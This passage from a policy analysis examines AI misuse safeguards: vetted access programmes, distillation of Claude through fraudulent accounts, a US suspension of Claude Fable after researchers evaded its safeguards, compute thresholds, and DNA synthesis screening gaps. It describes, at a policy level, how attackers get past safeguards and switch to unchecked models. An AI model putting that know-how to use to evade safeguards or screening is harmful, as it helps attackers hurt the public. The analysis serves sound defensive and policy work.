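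Checking an applicant's documents does little good if a criminal later steals the member's password. OpenAI therefore began requiring individual members to log in with a hardware security key on 1 September, and gave existing members until 1 October. The key stores a secret credential that never leaves the device, so a thief needs the device itself. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes this login protection from identity proofing, which links the account to a real person. Neither measure helps much against a verified member who turns to crime.

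Middlemen are another weak point. OpenAI forbids members to resell their access, pass it on or build it into products for outside customers. It may also limit access where it can't see who is using the model or why, as on some third-party platforms. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was then its most capable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes giving access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The stated aim was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic also committed $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and up to $100 million in usage credits.

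Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. A count of patched systems would be a better measure of the project's success, because finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maintainers write a patch and its users install it.

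Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach and now sells the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable is available to the public, with filters on dangerous subjects. Claude Mythos is available to vetted security teams and life scientists, who can apply through ongoing verification programmes.

### What survives when the attacker has an unchecked model

Identity checks and vetted access can keep some attackers out, deter others by removing their anonymity, leave evidence, and give defenders earlier access to models. If an attacker has a usable open-weight model, some of these protections lose much more of their effect than others.

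A rejected applicant loses only the extra help that the identity-checked model would have given over the best available substitute. For the opportunists Commey models, that may be nearly all of the help.

Identity checks can deter people who would pass them. A security consultant planning misuse could probably get vetted access with legitimate credentials, but knows that the provider could then give the police a name and a record of the work. That is a reason to choose an anonymous model, even a clearly worse one. Identity checks may therefore push some misuse towards open models.

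When someone runs a model at home, no provider has their name or a log of their use. An investigator may still find traces of earlier attempts on a hosted service, or files on a seized laptop. However, the absence of any record at OpenAI or Anthropic is poor evidence that a criminal worked without AI, much as a missing watermark is poor evidence that a picture is genuine.

The head start is different because a repaired flaw stays repaired whichever tool the attacker uses. Suppose a widely used program has 100 serious flaws that only the newest model can find, and its maintainers fix 15 a month. If attackers get an equally good unchecked model after four months, 40 flaws are left for them to find. If they get one after a month, 85 are left. The example assumes that users install patches promptly, which many don't, and it leaves out organisations that were not in the programme and had to wait.

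OpenAI seems to regard the advantage as temporary. When it launched Trusted Access, it wrote that many capable cyber models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and gave this as a reason to equip defenders first. The value of the head start depends on how long other developers take to catch up, and access to the restricted model can shorten that time.

### Distillation: how a checked model can help to make an unchecked one

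An attacker who can't pass a check may still benefit from somebody who got past it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The developer sends a stronger model a large number of prompts, stores the answers and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. For a prompt x and a stored answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, training adjusts the weaker model's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

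where p is the probability that the weaker model gives to the token the stronger one actually wrote. L falls as the weaker model gets better at predicting the stronger one's answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, because ordinary access through an app or API supplies the answers.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method legitimate in general, but accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of illicitly distilling Claude. Anthropic says they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

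The figures come from a competitor of the accused companies, and they count exchanges, not how much the other models improved. They also show why such campaigns are hard to spot. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 each, no more than a busy honest programmer might produce, so to detect a campaign a provider has to notice that the accounts are connected.

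DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their models. If those models did learn from Claude, anyone who downloads them gets the benefit without applying to Anthropic, and Claude's safeguards don't automatically come with them. A false identity, which usually helps one customer of a hosted provider, could in this case help create a substitute for Claude that anyone can use.

A weaker model trained on a stronger one's outputs learns only from what the stronger one writes, so a hosted model that refuses to write exploits supplies few examples of them. It still supplies plenty of good programming and careful planning, which are also useful in an attack. This limits what vetting can do, because providers keep their strictest checks for the tiers that give dangerous answers, while a developer can copy general skills from the public tier, where checks are lightest. Requiring a different person's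 passport for every account would make 24,000 accounts far harder to assemble, but millions of harmless customers would also have to provide passports.

### People the checks turn away

Even an accurate check can reject many more honest people than attackers, because most applicants are honest. Suppose 10,000 people apply for vetted access, 20 of them are attackers, and the check rejects 90% of the attackers and 3% of everyone else. It rejects 18 attackers and about 299 honest applicants. If 12 of those 18 attackers already have an adequate open model, the check has denied real help to only six, and has wrongly rejected roughly 50 honest applicants for each of the six. These rates are invented, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives real ones on its verification pages.

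OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region or to anyone under 18, and a person without a valid government ID can't complete an individual check. OpenAI also acknowledges that a technical issue in its verification process led it to mistakenly remove access from some Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised and invited those affected to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. Its support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

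Some users have complained on OpenAI's forum that they were refused access even after passing an identity check. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April says their work email address was not eligible for the new login security, so they opened a personal account, as OpenAI's support staff had suggested. They passed the identity check but were still refused. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* describes a similar experience in August 2025, and the user was "actively looking for alternatives". These complaints don't show how common such cases are.

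Identity checks reduce privacy even for people who pass them. TechRadar reported that some Claude users worried about what would happen to their documents. Anthropic says that it uses verification data only to confirm identity, never to train models, and that its contracts limit what Persona can do with the data. Businesses may be more concerned about providers keeping their conversations. A security company's prompts can contain a client's unpublished code and a list of its unrepaired flaws, and some firms will prefer to run a model on their own machines rather than leave that material with a provider for 30 days. Anthropic has said that its retention rule for Fable carries "real costs for us with customers".

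Defenders who never apply for vetted access also lose out. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. Vetted access partly remedies this by letting a provider relax its filters for professionals while keeping them strict for the public. But a defender who fails the check, or is put off by the paperwork, can turn to the same open-weight models as an attacker. When honest users leave, the provider loses revenue and defenders may end up with weaker tools.

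### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government imposed an identity requirement that Anthropic could not meet. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners on 9 June. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control directive ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department issued the directive.

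The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its existing identity checks would not have solved the problem, because it asked only some customers for a document, and a driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls based on users' nationality.

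The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had evaded some of Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable substitutes, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If so, an attacker who wanted what the Amazon report described could still have got it from another model after Fable went offline. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, which may have been about what else the method could get Fable to do.

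The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

In the meantime, users gained a new open-weight option when the Chinese company Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the directive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. The most detailed figures on whether users switched to open-weight models come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) used OpenRouter's data to calculate each company's weekly share of the text that users sent, measured in tokens. The table groups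 some of the companies together.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June (release and directive) | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Companies not listed | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

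*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. That seems too strong, because GLM gained 6.7 points while the four other Chinese companies lost 8.5, leaving the five together with a slightly smaller share at the end of June than in the week of the directive. Many GLM users may have come from another Chinese model, and a cheap, capable new release would have attracted some of them even without the directive. The zeros for GLM are also doubtful, since the analysis's own daily figures imply a share of one to two per cent before the new model came out.

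Anthropic's traffic rose from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable came out to 5.95 trillion in the week of the release, then fell by only about 5%, to 5.63 trillion, by the last week of June. Fable had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout, so the easiest substitute for most customers was probably the Claude model they had used the week before.

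A longer suspension might have had a larger effect. Chen and Soni, reporting for Reuters in July, found start-ups and smaller firms moving to Chinese models much faster than large corporations. Poe Zhao, an analyst they interviewed, expected "partial routing", in which developers send some work to a Chinese model and keep the rest where it is. In *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) notes that Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, and quotes another analyst who expected governments and companies to explore alternatives until Washington clarified its criteria.

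OpenRouter's figures also leave out people who download a model and run it themselves, as someone trying to avoid identity checks might well do. An evaluation by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but the agency notes that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

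## Controls on scarce inputs: computing power and synthetic DNA

If every route to a harm requires the same input, a control on that input should depend much less on the attacker's choice of tool than a refusal or an identity check does. A person who runs a downloaded model at home avoids every identity check, but a developer first had to train that model on a large number of specialised chips. Similarly, turning a chatbot's biological advice into a pathogen requires genetic material, whichever chatbot gave the advice.

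Controlling a scarce input works only if every route an attacker could take requires that input and the control covers nearly every source of it. Governments have tried to control computing power (often called "compute") and synthetic DNA. Computing power does badly on the first condition, and synthetic DNA currently does badly on the second.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, so regulators use training compute as a rough measure of what a model can do. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes compute as practical to regulate because it is easy to quantify and detect, governments can deny people access to it, and very few companies make the chips. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

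A developer can estimate the total for a training run before it starts:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the weights) and D the number of tokens in the training text. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and the training software needs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, roughly the dimensions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B from 2024:

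C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

This run uses 63% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The developer could enlarge the model to about 111 billion parameters, using the same training text, before reaching the threshold.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case N includes only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion per token needs about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same text. This is less than half as many as the 70-billion-parameter model needs, although the larger model may well be more capable. The number of operations is therefore a better measure of the cost of a training run than of the danger of the resulting model.

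### Reporting thresholds, cloud customers and the location of chips

In the EU, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties. According to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will. The rules for such models became enforceable in August 2026.

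President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a US federal threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model. None of these rules prohibits training a large model. They also rely on developers to come forward, and although a company with a legal department will probably do so, a secretive group will not.

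A cloud company could notice a secretive group's training run because it rents out the chips. A modern AI chip sustains perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, so the run above would occupy 2,000 of them for about three months. The company knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so it can calculate the maximum number of operations, but it usually can't tell what the customer is computing. A know-your-customer rule would require it to verify the customer's identity. If a customer divided the work among several cloud companies, each would see only part of it.

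Such checks have little legal basis. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report some of those customers' large training runs, but it had not finalized the rule by mid-2025. The EU's AI Act places its compute-based duties on model providers and does not require cloud companies to identify the customers who rent their chips.

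Chip-location checks apply to people who buy chips instead of renting them. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can send chips there through third countries. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to verify where the chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a server's message within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server.

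The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that they could do the tracking, although they never put this in writing.

A House committee passed a version of the bill in March. In November, Congress was considering including it in the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets the department choose the mechanism. The committee's version also allows "periodic" inspections, which need not be unannounced, so an owner might have time to move smuggled chips. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent provisions.

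Even a strict version would cover only chip exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. It could slow a foreign laboratory that wants to train a large model on smuggled hardware, but it would not affect a fraudster with one graphics card.

### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, through better algorithms or better data. Suppose a dangerous capability now takes R times as many operations as the threshold, and the number needed falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the requirement is R/gᵗ times the threshold. It reaches the threshold when gᵗ = R, which happens after

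t = ln R / ln g

years. With R = 5 and g = 3, that is 1.609 / 1.099, or about 1.5 years. From then on, a developer can build the same capability without reporting it.

Until recently, a common estimate of g was about 3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a figure of 2.83 from 2024. Later estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about 10.

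MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the computing power needed to match an existing capability falls, which is the rate that matters most for substitutes. It estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 16 or 60 per year, depending on how the data are averaged, and its author expects a factor of about 20 for the coming year. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, gives the range of published estimates as 3 to 60.

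| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Origin of the figure | Time until a run 5 times over the line falls below it | The same for a run 100 times over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Low end in *The Closing Window* | 1.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 8 months | 2 years |
| 20 | MIRI's expectation | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| 60 | High end in *The Closing Window* | 5 months | 1.1 years |

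Ten seems a reasonable working value for g, and it shortens the time the threshold in the first example stays effective from 18 months to eight. But the exact number deserves little weight. The individual estimates behind the median of 10 range from 2 to 400, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's author gives an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Because the formula uses the logarithm of g, the resulting time is less uncertain than g. Across MIRI's whole interval, a run at five times the threshold takes between four months and a little over two years to fall below it.

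Small groups may benefit more slowly than these figures suggest, for two reasons. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 may come from two innovations that help larger training runs more, so a group with a small cluster would gain less from them than a leading laboratory. Researchers also need chips to discover better algorithms, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out, so limits on compute may also slow the erosion. This second effect is weaker for an attacker who only has to read about a method that a large company has already published.

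A regulator can move the threshold, but it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, because developers' budgets have grown greatly since 2023. Raising the threshold would keep many ordinary models off the Commission's list. But if the aim is to keep covering a particular dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall as training a model with that capability takes less computing power, which makes the list even longer.

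The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which doesn't need the full Parliament's approval, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but as of April the Commission had not committed to an update.

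People who want much stricter controls also disagree about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which include thresholds. Those four would ban training altogether above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Under the lowest limit, the 70-billion-parameter model described above would be illegal.

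### Ways to get a capable model with little or no training

Erosion takes time, but an attacker can avoid most of the computing immediately by starting from somebody else's model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the computing needed for fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of that used in the original training. For the 70-billion-parameter example, that is under 6.3 × 10²² operations. Distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, also saves a great deal of computing. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that developers can reuse components of existing models or expand a small model into a larger one.

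Spreading a training run over many sites makes it harder to find, but does not reduce the total number of operations, so a legal threshold on that total still applies. A run of 10²⁵ operations would keep about 3,200 of the chips described above busy for three months. Divided among 200 sites, that is 16 chips each, about the size of the smallest cluster that any proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would regulate. Slow connections between sites make the training less efficient. Distributed training is probably a greater concern for governments that want to verify a treaty than for anyone trying to stop ordinary criminals, who do not need to train a large model.

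Developers and users can also get more out of a finished model by giving it more computing time to answer. The model may reason at greater length, or produce many answers from which the user keeps the best. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of solving a problem, and the user can recognise a correct solution, fifty attempts give a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of at least one success. The training total doesn't include this extra compute, and *Beyond Training* finds that no existing threshold regime attaches any duty to run-time compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time compute. That might describe a model's abilities better, but it would be difficult to enforce because the user decides how long to run a downloaded model.

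An attacker who downloads a finished model does not have to train one. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token for the model with 70 billion parameters. A fraudster generating a million messages of 500 tokens each would need 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, one ninety-thousandth of the number the developer used for training. A single chip working at the speed assumed above could do this in about two days, although chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training. No threshold or cloud check designed for training runs would detect this.

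So the first condition fails for most misuse. An attacker doesn't need training compute, because one developer can train a model that everyone else downloads. Controls on compute can still limit how many organisations can make the next generation of substitutes. Whether attackers get those substitutes then depends on what a fairly small number of developers do with the weights, and neither the EU's threshold nor a chip-location check prevents a developer from publishing them.

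### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Copying doesn't help in the same way with DNA, because a copied file of a genetic sequence can't infect anyone. Researchers who want the physical molecule usually send the sequence to a company that makes the DNA and ships it to them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this step from digital sequence to physical material as the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse.

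A DNA supplier that screens its orders uses software to compare each requested sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. A sequence match needn't lead to a refusal, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a virus. In *Closing the implementation gap*, Peresson and Stadler (2026) recommend a standard decision tree in which the supplier can accept the order, ask for more information, refuse it or refer it to the authorities.

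Attackers can evade screening even at suppliers that carry it out. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped worrying material to a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. The 36 included 12 of the 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with its own screening rules. Better software and stricter customer checks could reduce that failure rate, but they wouldn't affect suppliers that don't screen.

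### Who has to screen in 2026

Very few suppliers are legally required to screen. The US government's first guidance, issued in 2010, was voluntary. In 2024 the government adopted a framework directing recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screened. But the framework stemmed from Executive Order 14110, which also set the federal compute threshold, so its status became uncertain after President Trump revoked the order.

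The White House replaced the framework on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that NIST has verified. It must also check who its customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities, and keep its records for at least eight years. After a violation, a researcher's institution can lose its funding and be ineligible for up to five years.

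The policy takes effect in stages, with full effect in October 2027. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the main change as a move from suppliers vouching for themselves to outside verification. This change will mean a lot of work for NIST, whose duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who calls the shift real progress but isn't sure the funding will arrive.

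The larger gap is that the policy binds only people who take federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A lone attacker is even less likely to have a federal grant. The policy can still affect such a buyer indirectly if a supplier that wants federally funded customers decides to screen everyone, but nothing requires the supplier to do so.

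Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap. S. 3741, from Senators Cotton and Klobuchar, would require screening by every supplier that sells to US customers, along with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Large American DNA companies have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market, which makes commercial sense because they already pay for screening and compete with firms that don't. In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), scientists and former officials also called for a mandatory system.

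Other countries are at a similar stage or further behind. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory for all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU, with penalties of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* covers everyone who buys or sells them in the country, but compliance is voluntary. UK ministers were considering a legal duty in August, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). New Zealand's bill has stalled. China and India have no national policy, though some large Chinese suppliers belong to the industry consortium and say that they screen.

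### Suppliers that don't take part

Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide, or about 10%, have screening that an outsider can identify. Others may screen without saying so. Large suppliers are more likely to screen than small ones, so the share of orders screened is probably well above 10%. But as with chatbots, an attacker needs only one supplier that will fill the order.

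Screening by suppliers is much less effective against an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen. Suppose a buyer with a dangerous order tries suppliers at random. Suppliers that screen always catch the order and report it, and the rest ship it. If a share s of suppliers screen, the buyer sets off s / (1 − s) reports on average before getting the material. With 10% of suppliers screening, the average is 0.11 reports, and most buyers succeed at the first attempt. With 80% screening, the average is four reports, any of which could lead to a police investigation. But a buyer who knows in advance which suppliers don't screen sets off no reports, even if 99% of suppliers screen.

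*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the plans of the funder Sentinel Bio and includes both points among its goals for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen orders and customers, and it wants policies to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. The new US policy may work against the second goal, because the government will publish the list of Adherent Suppliers. Honest researchers need that list to know where they may buy. Anyone else can use it to see which companies have not qualified, although some of those will screen anyway.

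Suppliers that skip screening can be cheaper and faster, so competition alone won't make them screen. Peresson and Stadler cite a RAND Europe analysis that estimates the benefit of a mandatory EU system at €4.6 billion a year, compared with €193 million for voluntary measures. Estimates of losses from attacks that haven't happened are necessarily speculative, but one would expect a gap this large, more than twentyfold, if attackers go to the supplier with the weakest screening.

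A country's law can influence foreign suppliers that want to sell to its customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30–40% of purchases worldwide, and that a US rule for the whole market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. The other half would include orders placed with suppliers that have no American customers, and an attacker would look for those suppliers.

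### Benchtop machines

A benchtop synthesizer lets users make DNA in their own laboratory, much as they might run an AI model on their own computer. After buying the machine and chemicals, they don't need an outside company to make each sequence, so there may be no order for anyone to screen.

Unlike a downloaded model, a DNA synthesis machine can have a built-in check that is hard to remove. Under the new US policy, machines bought by federally funded laboratories must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The proposed EU act would also require built-in screening. If manufacturers add the same check to every machine they sell, private buyers will get it too.

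The US requirement covers only new machines. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that the many machines already in laboratories remain open to misuse. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back. For older machines in Europe, Peresson and Stadler suggest firmware updates where the design allows them, external screening modules, or a check by the institution before a job reaches the machine. All of these need the owner's cooperation, which a university would probably give but an attacker who bought a machine second-hand would not.

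### The two inputs compared

| | Computing power | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Very few makers of advanced chips, but many companies that rent them out | More than 700 known companies |
| What a supplier can detect | The size of a job, seldom its purpose; small jobs look like any others | The exact sequence ordered, and the customer |
| Making it oneself | Out of reach for advanced chips; unnecessary for anyone who can download a trained model | Possible with a benchtop machine and laboratory skills |
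| Trend | A given capability takes several times less training compute each year | Prices are falling and benchtop machines are spreading, while more governments are planning compulsory screening |

Computing power seems easier to control than synthetic DNA in that few factories make the chips, but DNA suppliers can see more of what they are helping to make. A cloud company that rents out 2,000 chips may not know whether the customer is training a weather model or a dangerous one. A DNA company has the full sequence before it makes anything and can ask the customer about it.

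The bigger difference is that a developer pays for training once and anyone with a copy of the weights benefits, while each attacker who relies on synthetic DNA has to obtain their own physical material. DNA screening therefore comes closer to the original idea of a control that works whichever AI model the attacker uses. It is still incomplete because, as Gronvall also points out, scientists can modify DNA in many ways without making it from scratch.

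Controls on compute are becoming harder to maintain. *The Closing Window* warns that they would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The prospects for DNA screening depend more on legislators, who could greatly increase coverage by requiring every supplier to screen. Delay would still have lasting effects, because each benchtop machine sold without a lock may stay in use for years after the law changes.

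## When attackers switch tools and when they give up

A buyer refused by one DNA company can try another, and a fraudster refused by a commercial chatbot can download an open-weight model. Either can also give up. Their choice depends as much on their next best option as on the safeguard, and the safeguard's developers usually don't control that option.

### The choice as a calculation

Let V be what success is worth to the attacker, p the chance of success with a particular tool, and c the cost of using that tool in money, time and effort. The attacker's expected gain from the tool is

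p·V − c

An attacker who reasons this way works out the gain for the covered tool and for each substitute, then picks the highest. Doing nothing gains zero, so the attacker gives up if every tool has a negative result. In this example, success is worth 100:

| Option | Chance of success | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered tool without its safeguard | 60% | 10 | 50 |
| Covered tool with its safeguard | 6% | 10 | −4 |
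| Substitute that is easy to set up | 35% | 15 | 20 |
| The same substitute if it is hard to set up | 35% | 40 | −5 |
| Doing nothing | none | 0 | 0 |

Without the safeguard, the attacker uses the covered tool. The safeguard makes that tool no longer worth using, so the attacker considers the substitute, switching to it if it costs 15 and giving up if it costs 40.

In both cases, the same safeguard cuts the chance of success on the covered tool by 90%. When the substitute is expensive, there is no attack, so the safeguard prevents all the harm. When the substitute is cheap, the chance of success falls only from 60% to 35%, so the safeguard prevents 42% of the harm. A provider that looks only at its own logs can't distinguish these outcomes, because the attacker disappears from the logs either way.

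When the chance of success with the covered tool falls below 30%, its expected gain drops below 20 and this attacker switches to the cheap substitute. Strengthening the safeguard further, to cut that chance to 6% or zero, prevents no more harm. Raising the substitute's cost above 35 would prevent more harm, because the attacker would then give up.

A more determined attacker will put up with more difficulty. If they value success at 150, the hard-to-install substitute has an expected gain of 0.35·150 − 40 = 12.5, so they switch where the first attacker gave up.

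The number of planned attacks also matters, because much of the cost of a substitute tool may come at the start. Suppose that 35 of the 40 goes on installing and testing it, and that each attack then costs 5 and is worth 35. One attack still loses 5, but two gain 2·(35 − 5) − 35 = 25, and twenty gain 565. A professional fraudster would therefore switch in some cases where someone planning a single attack over a grudge would not.

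### What the calculation leaves out

Attackers act on what they believe about their options. Someone who has never heard of open-weight models gives up even though a good substitute is free to download. Others may overrate a substitute, switch to it and fail.

Habit, like ignorance, can keep people from switching tools. People who know one chatbot well may keep rewording a request there when a different model would have answered at once. Habit mainly hinders the first switch, because somebody who has changed tools for one task will find it easier to use the new tool for the next.

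An impulsive attacker may value success highly for an hour and hardly at all the next day. Even a short delay can stop such a person, because V falls while they are still looking for another tool. The formula doesn't account for time, so it overstates how often impulsive attackers will switch.

Fear of being traced can make an attacker switch tools even when the covered tool would have helped. Suppose the covered tool refuses nothing, but its provider checks identities and the attacker sees a 10% chance of a punishment they would count as a loss of 400. The expected loss of 40 reduces their expected gain from 50 to 10, which is less than the cheap substitute offers, so they switch. Attackers can also use different tools for different parts of a task, so a safeguard may move only some of the work elsewhere.

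These omissions don't all bias the result in the same direction, and arithmetic can't show how often real people switch. Criminologists and economists have studied that question for about fifty years by looking at controls unrelated to AI.

### How often crime moves

Crime can be displaced to another place, time, target or method, or into a different kind of crime. The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, in which a control also reduces harm it doesn't directly cover. For example, a burglar who hears about new cameras on one street may also avoid the next street because they don't know where the cameras stop.

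The criminologists Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, looked for both effects in evaluations of situational crime prevention. This approach tries to make particular crimes harder or riskier, for instance with locks or better lighting, rather than to change offenders. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 included some information about what happened beyond what the measure directly targeted. Many of these covered several places or kinds of crime, which gave 574 observations in all. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

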